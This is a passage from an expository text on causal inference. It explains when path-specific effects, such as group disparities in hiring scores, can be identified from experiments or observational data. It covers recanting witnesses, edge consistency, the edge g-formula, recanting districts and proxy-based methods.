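The hiring graph contains the small kite, with Z as group, R as schooling, V as experience and Y as the score. It also has the arrows A→M and A→Y, but these cannot make the effect identifiable, because extra arrows only permit more kinds of influence and so rule out neither model. For larger graphs, *Complete Identification Methods for Causal Inference*, Shpitser's doctoral thesis (2008), builds similar pairs of models. In these models, each variable along the sides of the kite passes on full information about R, and everything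 outside the kite is irrelevant. The disagreement about R then always reaches the outcome, so the effect is not identified from experiments whenever a graph contains a recanting witness.

### Why more data does not help

The source of the trouble is easiest to see in the formula for the small kite. With Z = 1 along the path through V and Z = 0 along the other, the probability that Y = y is

Σ P(Y(r, v) = y) × P(V(r′) = v) × P(R(0) = r, R(1) = r′),

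where the sum runs over all values of r, r′ and v. An experimenter can measure P(Y(r, v) = y) by setting R and V, and P(V(r′) = v) by setting R alone. The last factor is the joint distribution of R(0) and R(1), which describes how often each pair of values occurs in the same unit. An experiment gives each unit either Z = 0 or Z = 1, so it shows one member of the pair and never both.

A larger sample makes the separate estimates of R(0) and R(1) more precise, but it doesn't show how the two values are paired within each applicant. In the hiring example, 60% of applicants would finish school in the reference group and 40% would in group 1. It could be that 20% would finish only in the reference group and nobody would finish only in group 1, or that 60% would finish only in the reference group and the other 40% only in group 1. Both possibilities produce the same two percentages, so data on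 more applicants cannot distinguish them.

Randomization does not supply the missing information either. Randomizing Z makes the two groups comparable, so we can estimate each distribution, but only separately. Randomizing R, say by assigning schooling by lottery, shows how experience and scores respond to schooling, but it overrides the response to Z that we wanted to measure. Observing the same patient first without the drug and then with it works only if we also assume that neither the passage of time nor the first round changed how the patient responds.

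It is also usually a mistake to assume that R(0) and R(1) are independent and multiply their probabilities, because the two values belong to the same person. An applicant whose parents could pay for tutoring would be more likely to finish school in either group. Avin and colleagues represent this dependence by drawing the two hypothetical worlds side by side, with the same unmeasured background factors affecting both. If we could observe those factors, we could treat the two outcomes separately. In the counterexample, an experimenter who could see each unit's type would need only one round with Z = 0 and one with Z = 1 to recover the whole table.

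This also explains why natural direct effects are often computable even though they mix incompatible settings. With experience as the only mediator, nobody observes Y(1, M(0)) either. But its pieces, Y(1, m) and M(0), are potential outcomes of different variables. If those variables have no hidden common cause, it is at least reasonable to treat the pieces as independent. That is harder to justify for R(0) and R(1), which are potential outcomes of the same variable and share all its background causes.

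The problem also arises for counterfactuals other than path-specific effects. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) discusses the joint distribution of an outcome under two treatments, which it calls the "probability of necessity and sufficiency" after Pearl. This measures, for example, how often a patient would recover with a drug but stay ill without it. The paper notes that experiments cannot identify it without additional assumptions such as monotonicity, which means that the treatment never moves anyone's outcome in the unexpected direction. In the counterexample, assuming that Z = 1 never raises R would rule out Model 1, where R goes from 0 to 1 for type 1.

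Such an assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject. In an example about physical activity and diabetes, *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists the information a researcher might try to obtain. It labels ordinary trials as realizable, but it labels the probability that activity causes diabetes in an individual as an assumption, because no trial can measure it. A researcher can still set that probability to zero on medical grounds.

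More elaborate experiments would not remove the obstacle. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study systems in which an experimenter can feed different versions of an input to different mechanisms acting on the same unit. Changing the name on a résumé does roughly this, since the name signals one group to the employer while the applicant's record was formed in another. But a single mechanism produces the applicant's schooling, so learning both L(0) and L(1) for one applicant would require that person to go through school twice.

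The pairing matters in the hiring example because the employer values experience more in applicants who finished school, so the average score depends on how often applicants have both. In a linear model without such an interaction, the pairing does not affect the average, and the effect can be computed despite the recanting witness.

### Two rules for simplifying the graph

A recanting witness blocks identification. Avin and colleagues also prove that if the graph has no hidden common causes and no recanting witness, the effect is identified. Their proof uses two rules for moving switched-off arrows without changing the effect.

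- **Rule 1.** If every arrow out of a variable is off, switch those arrows on and switch off every arrow into that variable instead.
- **Rule 2.** If every path from Z to Y that uses a switched-off arrow also has another switched-off arrow further upstream, switch the downstream arrow back on.

Rule 1 is safe because everything after the variable responds to its reference value whether or not the rule is applied. Rule 2 is safe because a variable with no open path from Z already has its reference value, so switching off an arrow out of it does nothing. Both rules assume that every switched-off arrow lies on some path from Z to Y. In his thesis, Shpitser adds a third rule that discards switched-off arrows that are not on such a path.

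For the AZT question about painkillers, we begin by switching off the arrow from painkillers to survival. That is the only arrow out of painkillers, so under Rule 1 we switch off the arrow from headaches to painkillers instead. That is the only arrow out of headaches, so we apply the rule again and switch off the arrow from AZT to headaches instead. Now the only switched-off arrow starts at AZT.

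For antibiotics, we first switch off the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Rule 1 then moves the block to the arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics, but we cannot move it any further. Rule 1 no longer applies because pneumonia's direct arrow to survival is still on, and Rule 2 does not apply because the arrow from AZT to pneumonia is on.

These are the only two ways the process can end. It must stop because Rule 1 moves blocks toward Z, Rule 2 removes them, and the graph has no loops. Suppose neither rule applies but some switched-off arrow still starts at a variable other than Z. The furthest downstream of these variables must also have an arrow toward Y that is on, since Rule 1 does not apply. Every later arrow on that route is on too, because no variable further downstream has a switched-off arrow. Since Rule 2 does not apply, an open path leads to the variable from Z. The variable is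 therefore a recanting witness, with an open path from Z and both an open path and a switched-off path to Y.

If there is no witness, we can rearrange the graph until all the switched-off arrows start at Z. Every other variable then takes a single value and passes it along all its outgoing arrows, so the formula never needs two potential outcomes of one variable. Without hidden common causes, potential outcomes of different variables are independent once we set their direct causes. The answer is then a sum of products of probabilities that experiments can measure, as in the painkiller formula. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that this independence extends to outcomes under conflicting settings of Z, so it is an assumption that no experiment can check.

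The theorem means that every identified path-specific effect is equivalent to one that switches off only arrows leaving the cause, a condition that later work such as *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) calls edge consistency. Natural direct and indirect effects with a single mediator both satisfy this condition. The test runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. Earlier methods searched for a derivation of the effect from logical axioms, with no limit on how long the search might take, and they could not prove that an effect was not identifiable. When there are hidden common causes, a recanting witness still rules out identification, but the absence of one no longer guarantees it.

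## Which path effects can be computed from data, and by what formula?

Avin and colleagues asked what could be learned from perfect experiments, but people who study a disparity usually have only records of each applicant's group, schooling, experience and score. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen published a general answer for such data in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2016. It covers any causal graph in which every common cause is measured, and it gives a test for whether an effect can be computed and a formula for computing it. They did this partly because earlier results were scattered and hard to compare. Two researchers could draw the same graph but attach different assumptions to it, and an effect could be identified under one set but not the other.

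### Setting a variable, an arrow or a path

The answer builds on three kinds of intervention. A node intervention sets A to one value for everything it affects, an edge intervention sets A separately for each arrow leaving it, and a path intervention sets A separately for each path. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen illustrate an edge intervention with nicotine-free cigarettes. If smoking harmed the heart only through nicotine, giving people these cigarettes would set smoking to "no" for the heart and leave it at "yes" for everything else.

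In the hiring example, the general nested counterfactual given earlier covers all three:

Y(a, L(a′), M(a″, L(a‴)))

Here a is the value on A→Y, a′ the value on A→L→Y, a″ the value on A→M→Y and a‴ the value on A→L→M→Y.

A path intervention sets the four values independently, which gives 2⁴ = 16 settings. An edge intervention requires a′ = a‴, because the paths that receive these two values both leave A by the arrow to L. That leaves 2³ = 8 settings, which are the eight rows of the earlier table of mean scores. A node intervention assigns the same value to all four paths, which leaves two settings, Y(0) and Y(1). Every node intervention is therefore also an edge intervention, and every edge intervention is also a path intervention.

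### Two sets of assumptions for one graph

A graph shows which variables directly affect which others, but it does not determine how the potential outcomes of different variables are related. In the graph with arrows A→M, A→Y and M→Y, where each variable is 0 or 1, M has two potential outcomes, M(0) and M(1), and Y has four: Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0) and Y(1,1). In Y's potential outcomes, the first number is the value of A and the second is the value of M.

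James Robins's model has the forbidding name "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph", or FFRCISTG. For the small graph it asserts that

A, M(a) and Y(a, m) are mutually independent, for each choice of a and m.

The same a appears in both potential outcomes. An experimenter could in principle set A to a, record the resulting M, then set M to m and record Y, so each statement concerns potential outcomes that could be observed together. Steen and Vansteelandt report that such models are called single-world models for this reason.

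Pearl's model is the nonparametric structural equation model with independent errors, or NPSEM-IE. It asserts that three whole sets are mutually independent:

{A}, {M(0), M(1)} and {Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0), Y(1,1)}.

This model makes all the assumptions of the single-world model and adds assumptions that mix settings, such as the independence of M(0) and Y(1, m). It is a multiple-worlds model because M(0) occurs only if A is 0 and Y(1, m) only if A is 1.

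The added statements are easy to miss because they follow from a familiar way of writing causal models. Steen and Vansteelandt write the small graph as equations in which M is a function of A and a background term ε_M, and Y is a function of A, M and a background term ε_Y. M(0) and M(1) then depend on chance only through ε_M, and all four versions of Y only through ε_Y. If the two background terms are independent, every version of M is independent of every version of Y, whatever the values of A. An analyst who writes these equations with independent errors has therefore made the multiple-worlds assumptions.

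Neither model restricts how M(0) and M(1) are related, because they are in the same set and the independence holds only between sets. A recanting witness therefore remains a problem even under the stronger assumptions.

### What the weaker assumptions can deliver

In a fully observed graph, the single-world model is enough to predict the result of any ordinary experiment from observed data. The tool is Robins's g-formula, which for the hiring example is

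E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y | A=a, L=l, M=m] × P(M=m | A=a, L=l) × P(L=l | A=a),

where the sum runs over all values l and m. Each factor describes one variable given its direct causes, and A has the value a wherever it appears.

In the first of their two main theorems, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that an edge intervention is identified in the single-world model if and only if it is node consistent, meaning that all the arrows that lead from a variable toward the outcome carry the same value. A node consistent edge intervention is equivalent to an ordinary intervention, so the g-formula applies. Without node consistency, the effect cannot be determined under the single-world model, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables.

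They prove the second half with two models built from coin flips. A is a fair coin, and it affects two variables, B and C, which do not affect each other. Two more fair coins determine B and C as follows:

| | B(0) | C(0) | B(1) | C(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | coin 1 | coin 2 | reverse of coin 1 | reverse of coin 2 |
| Model 2 | coin 2 | coin 1 | coin 1 | coin 2 |

In both models, B and C behave like two independent fair coins, whatever value an experimenter gives A. Both models satisfy the single-world assumptions, and no experiment can distinguish them.

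Now suppose that an outcome Y is 1 only when B and C are both 1. Set A to 0 along A→B and to 1 along A→C. In Model 1, B is coin 1 and C is the reverse of coin 2, so both are 1 a quarter of the time. In Model 2, B and C are both coin 2, so both are 1 half the time. With A set to 0 along both edges, the average of Y is 1/4 in both models. The effect along A→C→Y is therefore zero in Model 1 and +1/4 in Model 2.

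B and C each have a single route to Y, so there is no recanting witness here. The difficulty is that B(0) and C(1) may be related. The multiple-worlds model assumes they are unrelated, which excludes Model 2, where B(0) and C(1) are the same coin flip, and keeps Model 1.

This is a problem for disparity research because even the direct effect of group on score, the simplest path-specific effect, is not node consistent: it assigns 1 to A→Y and 0 to the other arrows. The direct effect is therefore not identified without the stronger assumptions.

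### The edge g-formula

Under the multiple-worlds model, every edge intervention is identified in a fully observed graph. The formula is a small change to the g-formula. We still multiply one conditional probability for each variable given its direct causes, but each arrow out of A now supplies its own value. If the arrows to L, M and Y carry a_L, a_M and a_Y, the mean score is

Σ E[Y | A=a_Y, L=l, M=m] × P(M=m | A=a_M, L=l) × P(L=l | A=a_L).

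This is the edge g-formula for the hiring example. Its derivation has four steps:

1. Split the joint probability of schooling, experience and score under the intervention into the probability of the schooling, the probability of the experience given that schooling, and the probability of the score given both. This is the chain rule, which holds for any variables.
2. Replace each variable by the potential outcome it equals under the intervention. For an applicant whose schooling is l, experience is M(a_M, l). If the experience is m, the score is Y(a_Y, l, m).
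3. Drop the conditioning. M(a_M, l) is independent of L(a_L), and Y(a_Y, l, m) is independent of both, because they are potential outcomes of different variables.
4. Replace each remaining probability by an observed one. For example, P(M(a_M, l) = m) equals P(M=m | A=a_M, L=l), because people who actually have group a_M and schooling l show us M(a_M, l), and no hidden common cause makes them unrepresentative.

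Only step 3 requires the multiple-worlds assumptions, and only when the arrows carry different values. If a_L, a_M and a_Y are all equal, the single-world model justifies the step, and the formula reduces to the g-formula.

We can now check one of the mixed averages given earlier. Suppose A→Y and A→M carry 1 and A→L carries 0, so that applicants have the reference group's schooling but gain experience and receive scores as members of group 1. We take the share who finished school, 60%, from the reference group. We take the chances of having experience from group 1, where they are 60% for those who finished school and 20% for those who did not. The scoring rule for group 1 is 0.2L + 0.2M + 0.3LM, because the employer's deduction of 0.1 cancels the constant.

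| Schooling | Experience | Share of applicants | Mean score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.252 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.0 | 0.000 |

The products sum to 0.316, as before. Every number in the calculation is a rate an analyst could get from the employer's records. But the records have to include people of each kind the calculation uses. If nobody in group 1 had experience without having finished school, for example, the third row would have no mean score to use.

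With a single mediator, the edge g-formula becomes a well-known result. In the small graph, we place 1 on A→Y and 0 on A→M, which gives

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y | A=1, M=m] × P(M=m | A=0).

If we subtract E[Y(0)], which is the same expression with A = 0 in both places, we get the natural direct effect:

Σ (E[Y | A=1, M=m] − E[Y | A=0, M=m]) × P(M=m | A=0).

This is Pearl's mediation formula. It compares the two groups at each level of the mediator and averages the differences, weighting them by the reference group's distribution of the mediator. In the hiring example, we can treat schooling and experience together as one mediator with four possible values. The employer deducts 0.1 from group 1 at every combination of the two, so the weighted average is −0.100 whatever the weights.

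The formula extends to graphs with measured background variables that influence A, M and Y. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) gives the version with a set of such variables, W:

P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ P(Y=y | A=a, M=m, W=w) × P(M=m | A=a′, W=w) × P(W=w).

The averaging over W works as in the adjustment formula. That paper also lets the value on an arrow depend on the person. Its motivating case is HIV care, where a doctor might want the treatment plan with the best chemical effect for each patient, with adherence (how faithfully patients take the drug) held at a reference level.

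An edge intervention can also leave some arrows alone, which then carry each person's actual value of A. For example, we might place 0 on A→Y and nothing on the other two arrows. This describes an employer who scores everyone as a member of the reference group, while applicants keep their actual schooling and experience. If half the applicants are in each group, the average score rises from (0.492 + 0.224)/2 = 0.358 to (0.492 + 0.324)/2 = 0.408. This intervention also needs the multiple-worlds model, because for members of group 1 the score responds to A = 0 while schooling and experience respond to A = 1.

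### Edge consistency

The second main theorem is that a path intervention is identified in the multiple-worlds model if and only if it is edge consistent. The edge g-formula then gives its effect. A path intervention is edge consistent if it assigns the same value to all paths that begin with the same arrow. Leaving a path out counts as assigning it a different value, because the path then carries the actual value of A. In the hiring example, edge consistency requires only that a′ = a‴.

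The theorem has two preliminary conditions, which Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call "live" and "proper". A path in the intervention is live if the value placed on it can reach the outcome without another part of the intervention overriding it. For example, if an intervention places a value on A→M and also fixes the value that M→Y transmits, the value on A→M can't affect the outcome, so we can delete it without changing the answer. The theorem applies after such deletions, since conflicts that can't affect the outcome don't matter. The first theorem has the same condition for arrows.

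A set of paths is proper if none of them is the beginning of another. Placing 1 on A→L→M and 0 on A→L→M→Y would break this rule, because experience would have to respond to two different values of A when it affects the score. For effects of one attribute on one outcome, the set is always proper, because every path ends at Y and so cannot be the beginning of a longer one.

One direction of the proof assumes that all paths beginning with the same arrow out of A carry the same value. We can then assign that value to the arrow. Working back from Y, we find the same value each time we reach A through that arrow, so the nested counterfactual does not change. The path intervention is therefore equivalent to an edge intervention, and the edge g-formula applies.

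For the other direction, suppose two paths begin with the same arrow, A→B, but one carries the value 1 and the other 0. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen reduce the graph to those two paths and construct two models that satisfy the multiple-worlds assumptions. The models predict the same result for every experiment but different values for the path-specific effect.

The starting point is the three-type models of Z and R from the previous section, with A replacing Z and B replacing R. The two models have the same distribution of B(0) and the same distribution of B(1), but different joint distributions of the pair. The multiple-worlds model allows both because it does not restrict how potential outcomes of the same variable are related.

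The disagreement then has to reach Y. Each later variable on the two paths can be a noisy copy of the one before it, matching it, say, 90% of the time. This noise shrinks a difference between two distributions but never removes it. Where the paths meet again, a suitable rule for combining them turns the different pairings into different outcome frequencies. As before, both models remain possible when the removed arrows are put back.

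A recanting witness always produces this kind of conflict. If R is a witness, every arrow is on along one route from A through R to Y. Another route follows the same arrows to R but then includes a switched-off arrow. The two routes share their first arrow out of A, but the first route carries 1 and the second carries 0. In the hiring example, the shared arrow is A→L and the witness is L.

Edge consistency can also fail in ways that Avin and colleagues' definition does not cover. They allowed each path to be only on or off, but with three groups an analyst could place group 1's value on A→L→Y and group 2's value on A→L→M→Y. Neither path is off, yet schooling must take two values at once. The same problem can arise when the paths never meet again after schooling. Suppose two employers score the same applicants, and we want to know how many would pass the first screening with the schooling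 they would have had in group 1 and also pass the second with the schooling they would have had in the reference group. We can compute each pass rate separately, but the share who would pass both depends on how L(0) and L(1) are paired.

### Checking an effect by hand

For an attribute with two values and one outcome, the two theorems give a procedure that takes a few minutes with pencil and paper:

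1. List every path from A to Y. Mark a path 1 if it is among those of interest and 0 if it is not.
2. Sort the paths by their first arrow. If two paths with the same first arrow have different marks, stop, because the effect is not identified in either model.
3. Otherwise, write the marks on the arrows out of A. If all the arrows have the same mark, the single-world model is enough, and the g-formula gives the mean.
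4. If the marks differ, decide whether to accept the multiple-worlds assumptions. If so, put the marks into the edge g-formula.

The effect is the mean minus E[Y(0)]. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen present their general version as a flowchart, which starts with an extra check for interventions that set some paths to people's actual values.

The results for the hiring example are as follows:

| Paths of interest | Mark on A→Y | Mark on A→M | Mark on A→L | Effect |
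|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.100 |
| A→M→Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.076 |
| A→L→Y | 0 | 0 | conflict | not identified |
| A→L→M→Y | 0 | 0 | conflict | not identified |
| Through L: A→L→Y and A→L→M→Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.104 |
| Through M: A→M→Y and A→L→M→Y | 0 | 1 | conflict | not identified |
| Not through L: A→Y and A→M→Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.176 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.268 |

Of the 16 possible sets of paths, only the empty set and the full set pass at step 3. Another six need the multiple-worlds assumptions, and schooling is a recanting witness for the remaining eight.

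Analysts are most likely to be misled by the difference between effects through schooling (L) and through experience (M), because they sound alike and each covers two paths. The set through schooling contains both paths that begin with A→L, but the set through experience contains only one of them. An analyst can therefore compute how much of the gap passes through schooling but not how much passes through experience, even though the data on the two are equally good.

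The same obstacle arises in another form when there is a single mediator. Steen and Vansteelandt give the usual condition for natural direct and indirect effects, which is that the treatment must not affect any variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Schooling violates this condition when experience is the mediator, because group affects schooling, and schooling affects both experience and the score. Leaving schooling out of the graph would not help, because it would then be an unmeasured common cause of experience and the score, and the formulas would no longer apply.

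One identified effect, the one along A→M→Y alone, does involve experience. Steen and Vansteelandt note that other writers call it the partial or semi-natural indirect effect. It measures the loss from having less experience than reference group members with the same schooling, and it leaves out any experience lost because of missed schooling. Presenting the −0.076 as "the effect of experience" would understate the role of experience if missed schooling also reduced people's experience, as it does in our example.

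Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen make a similar choice in their main example. Patients in a long-term HIV study received a drug at doses that changed over time, and the results were disappointing. The study could have disappointed because the drug worked badly or because patients failed to take it. The drug can affect adherence directly, or it can have toxic side effects that lead patients to skip doses. Toxicity also affects health in other ways. They define the effect through adherence as the effect along paths whose first arrow runs from a dose to adherence. This keeps the effect edge consistent, but doses skipped because of side effects then count toward the other part of the total effect. That matters to anyone using the result to decide between a better drug and better support for patients. Their graph also contains an unmeasured cause of several variables, which calls for a further test.

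### Effects on the members of one group

The same framework covers the effect of treatment on the treated, which is the effect of A among people who actually have A = 1. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen note that this effect is of interest in tort cases because these are the people who were exposed. Zhang and Bareinboim used averages of this kind to split the observed disparity.

For one attribute with two values, some algebra is enough. Everyone has either A = 0 or A = 1, and people with A = 0 already show us Y(0), so

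P(Y(0)=y | A=1) = [P(Y(0)=y) − P(Y=y, A=0)] / P(A=1).

In the invented example about criminal convictions, the employer would hire 12.5% of all applicants if nobody had a conviction. Half of the applicants have no conviction, and the employer hires 5.15% of them, which is 2.575% of all applicants. The formula gives (12.5 − 2.575)/0.5 = 19.85%, the same figure we got earlier by weighting men and women.

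The algebra does not work when there are several treatments or when a treatment has more than two values, so Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen write the problem as a path intervention. Paths to the outcome carry the values we want to study, while paths to the treatments themselves carry people's actual values, because we need to know which treatments each person received. As before, edge consistency determines whether the effect can be computed from data.

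Identification can fail even in a small graph. Suppose W affects A, A affects M and Y, and M affects Y. Among people with particular actual values of W and M, we want to know what Y would be if W and M had other values. This Y depends on the value A would take under the new W, while the actual M depends on the value A takes under the actual W. The paths W→A→Y and W→A→M both begin with W→A, so the quantity is not identified.

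Some causal questions cannot be written as path interventions. One is the direct effect of group on the score among applicants who would have the same experience in either group. This question concerns a type of person rather than a route through the graph. To identify those applicants, we would need to know both M(0) and M(1) for the same person. We cannot answer the question under either the single-world or the multiple-worlds model.

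## What happens when some causes are unmeasured?

The formulas for fully observed graphs work only if the analyst has measured every common cause, and an employer's records rarely include them all. An analyst might even be tempted to leave out a recanting witness on purpose, since a graph containing only group, experience and score has no recanting witness.

### Leaving the witness out

Suppose the employer ignores both group and experience, and passes 60% of applicants who finished school and 10% of those who did not. The rates of schooling and experience are as before. The pass rate is then 40% in the reference group and 30% in group 1. The whole 10-point gap runs along A→L→Y, and none of it runs through experience, which the employer ignores.

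An analyst with no data on schooling would apply the mediation formula to experience alone. In the reference group, 75% of applicants with experience finished school, compared with 33% of those without. Their pass rates are therefore 47.5% and 26.7%, so experience seems to raise the pass rate by 20.8 points. Since 36% of group 1 has experience, compared with 64% of the reference group, the formula attributes 0.28 × 20.8 = 5.8 points to experience. That is more than half of the gap, even though the path through experience contributes nothing to it.

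The formula fails because schooling is now a hidden common cause of experience and scores, and one that group itself affects.

### Two-headed arrows and districts

Researchers draw a hidden common cause as a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects. Any route from one visible variable to another that passes only through hidden ones becomes an ordinary arrow. If we drop schooling from the hiring graph, we get A→M, A→Y, M→Y and M↔Y. The arrow A→Y now covers both the scorer's response to group and the old path A→L→Y.

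A district is a set of variables connected by two-headed arrows, either directly or through other variables in the set. A variable with no two-headed arrow is a district by itself. If the graph contains L↔M and M↔Y, then L, M and Y form one district, even though L and Y share no hidden cause.

Districts matter because the edge g-formula multiplies one probability per variable, which requires the potential outcomes of different variables to be independent. Within a district, hidden common causes rule out that independence, so we need a single factor for the joint distribution of all the district's variables. An experiment can supply that factor if every arrow from A into the district carries the same value. If one arrow carries 1 and another carries 0, we can't observe the resulting values together in the same person in any experiment.

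Shpitser turned this into a test that generalizes the recanting witness:

1. Remove A, and every variable that does not lead to Y.
2. Sort the remaining variables into districts.
3. For each district, look at the paths to Y that enter it directly from A. If some are among the paths of interest and others are not, it is a recanting district.

The two conflicting paths may enter the district at the same variable. If that variable is the only one in the district, it is a recanting witness. Shpitser proved that, under the multiple-worlds assumptions, perfect experiments determine a path-specific effect if and only if the graph has no recanting district.

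### A graph that fails

The hiring graph without schooling fails the test because M and Y form one district, and the effect through experience requires setting A to 1 on A→M and to 0 on A→Y.

Shpitser's proof uses variables that record whether the number of 1s among their causes is odd. For this graph, let U be a hidden fair coin that affects both M and Y. In Model 1, M is 1 if exactly one of A and U is 1, and Y is 1 if an odd number of A, M and U are 1. Model 2 has the same rules without A, so M equals U, and Y is 1 if M and U differ.

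If M and Y receive the same value of A, M is a fair coin and Y is always 0 in both models. If an experimenter sets M, Y becomes a fair coin in both, so no experiment can distinguish the models. But if we send A = 1 to M and A = 0 to Y, Y is always 1 in Model 1 and always 0 in Model 2. The effect through M is therefore as large as possible in Model 1 and zero in Model 2.

### A graph that passes

If schooling is measured again, but unmeasured diligence both helps people finish school and impresses the scorer, the graph gains the arrow L↔Y. Its districts are {L, Y} and {M}. For the effect along A→M→Y, the arrows from A to L and from A to Y both carry 0, and the arrow from A to M carries 1. Neither district receives conflicting values, so the effect passes the test despite the hidden cause, and the edge g-formula still gives the correct value, −0.076.

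The direct effect can no longer be computed, because it assigns 1 to A→Y and 0 to A→L. In the fully observed graph, the effects along six sets of paths could be computed under the multiple-worlds assumptions. The next table shows which of these effects, measured from the reference condition, can still be computed with each kind of hidden cause.

| Hidden common cause of | Districts | Effects that survive |
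|---|---|---|
| L and M | {L, M}, {Y} | A→Y (−0.100); the other three paths together (−0.168) |
| L and Y | {L, Y}, {M} | A→M→Y (−0.076); the other three paths together (−0.204) |
| M and Y | {M, Y}, {L} | both paths through L (−0.104); the other two together (−0.176) |
| any two of these pairs | {L, M, Y} | none |

The total effect survives in every row, because nothing hidden affects A.

The loss of the direct effect in the L and Y row is a problem for ordinary audits, which commonly regress scores on group while controlling for schooling and experience. Fewer members of group 1 finish school, so those who do may be more diligent than those who finish in the reference group. If the scorer rewards diligence, that would offset part of the deduction for group membership, and the regression would understate the deduction. Shpitser describes this as "explaining away", in which holding schooling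 fixed makes group predictive of the hidden cause, even if the two were unrelated to begin with. The bias arises even when every relationship is linear.

Shpitser's example resembles the HIV study described earlier. The graph covers two months of treatment, and a patient's unmeasured general health influences both side effects and survival. Side effects in the two months and survival form one district, while adherence in each month is its own district. For the effect through adherence, only the drug's arrows into adherence are active, so no district receives both active and inactive arrows from the drug, and the effect can be identified. It could not be identified if a hidden factor, such as depression, affected both side effects and adherence in the second month.

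It would also fail if adherence in the first month influenced side effects in the second, which seems likely because patients who skip pills have fewer side effects. First-month adherence would then be an ordinary recanting witness. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen later defined the effect by its first arrow, which avoids this problem but not the previous one.

If a path-specific effect passes the district test, experiments would be enough to compute it. To compute it from records, we must also be able to compute the total effect from them, and Shpitser proves that these two conditions are enough. In the invented example of criminal convictions, an analyst who did not know the applicants' sex could not compute the total effect of a conviction, and so could not split it either. When both conditions hold, we can take the formula for the total effect and put the reference value of A into the factors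 for districts that A reaches by switched-off arrows.

### Effects within a subgroup

All the effects so far are averages over everyone, and an average can hide unfairness. If a scorer deducts points from the women in group 1 and adds the same number for the men, the average direct effect can be zero. Even when an effect has the same sign for everyone, its size may differ between people. In the hiring example, the average effect along A→M→Y is −0.076, but it is −0.100 for applicants who would finish school if they were in the reference group and −0.040 for the rest, because the employer gives less credit for experience without schooling.

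Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, give an algorithm for such cases and mention fairness constraints for particular subpopulations as one use. They replace A with a separate copy for each arrow that leaves it, so that sending different values along different arrows becomes an ordinary intervention on the copies. The algorithm then has three steps:

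1. For each characteristic that defines the subgroup, check whether observing its value is equivalent to setting it. If so, set it instead.
2. Use the district test and the associated formula to find the joint distribution of the outcome and the remaining characteristics.
3. Divide by the probability of the remaining characteristics.

The algorithm is complete, meaning that if it fails, no other method can compute the effect from the same data and assumptions.

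An effect can be computable on average but not within a subgroup. Suppose some applicants come with a referral, which affects neither their experience nor their score. Family contacts help people get referrals and experience, while charm helps them get referrals and higher scores. The employer's records include neither contacts nor charm. Across all applicants, contacts and charm are unrelated, so experience and score have no hidden common cause. But among referred applicants, those without contacts mostly got their referrals through charm, so experience and score are linked in a way that the employer can't correct for using its records. In the test, asking about referred applicants adds referral to the outcomes. Referral then joins experience and score in one district, which receives conflicting values of A.

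The effect also depends on which values of the characteristic we use. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* notes that Malinsky and colleagues condition on the values people would have under the intervention, while the definition of a path-specific counterfactual effect used in fairness research conditions on their actual values. The figures of −0.100 and −0.040 are of the first kind, because they sort applicants by the schooling they would have had in the reference group. A rejected member of group 1 who finished school would more naturally ask about the effect among group 1 members who did. To answer, we would need to know how many of them would also have finished school in the reference group. That again depends on the pairing of L(0) and L(1), so we cannot compute this version even though schooling is in the data.

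### Proxies for a hidden witness

A dataset that omits a common cause may still include proxies, which are variables that carry information about it. Proximal causal inference is a family of methods that use two proxies to correct for the unmeasured cause. Two papers from 2026 apply these methods to path-specific effects.

Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, study the hiring graph with the witness L hidden. They allow a further hidden common cause of L and Y, and they aim to recover the effect along A→M→Y. Their two proxies, Z and W, have to satisfy different conditions:

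- **Z** may depend on A, but once we know L and A, it must tell us nothing more about M or Y.
- **W** may affect Y, but once we know L, it must tell us nothing more about A, M or Z.

These conditions hold within levels of any measured background variables. Both proxies must also vary enough with L. If all three are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as L.

In the original hiring example, suppose 80% of applicants who finished school pass a reading test W, compared with 30% of the others. To get the effect along A→M→Y, we need the mean score when applicants gain experience at group 1's rates but the employer treats them as members of the reference group. That mean is 0.60 for applicants who finished school and 0.14 for those who did not. If we assign 0.784 to everyone who passes the test and −0.136 to everyone who fails, these values average 0.60 among those who finished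 school and 0.14 among the rest. In the reference group 60% pass the test, so the overall average is 0.6 × 0.784 − 0.4 × 0.136 = 0.416. This matches the earlier calculation and gives the effect of −0.076 without using any individual's schooling.

A rule that assigns values in this way is called a bridge function. Because schooling is hidden, the analyst has to find the bridge function with the help of Z:

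1. In the reference group, find a function of W and M whose average equals the average score at every combination of Z and M.
2. In group 1, find a function of W alone whose average equals the average of the first function at every value of Z.
3. Average the second function over the reference group.

The order of the groups matches the edge g-formula, which takes the score from the reference group, experience from group 1 and schooling from the reference group.

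Wu and colleagues tested their preferred estimator, which combines several kinds of bridge function, on simulated data sets of 1,000 people each. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time in one set-up and 91.7% in another. Treating the proxies as if they were the witness itself gave intervals that contained the true value only 21% to 34% of the time. All the simulated relationships were linear, which made the test fairly easy.

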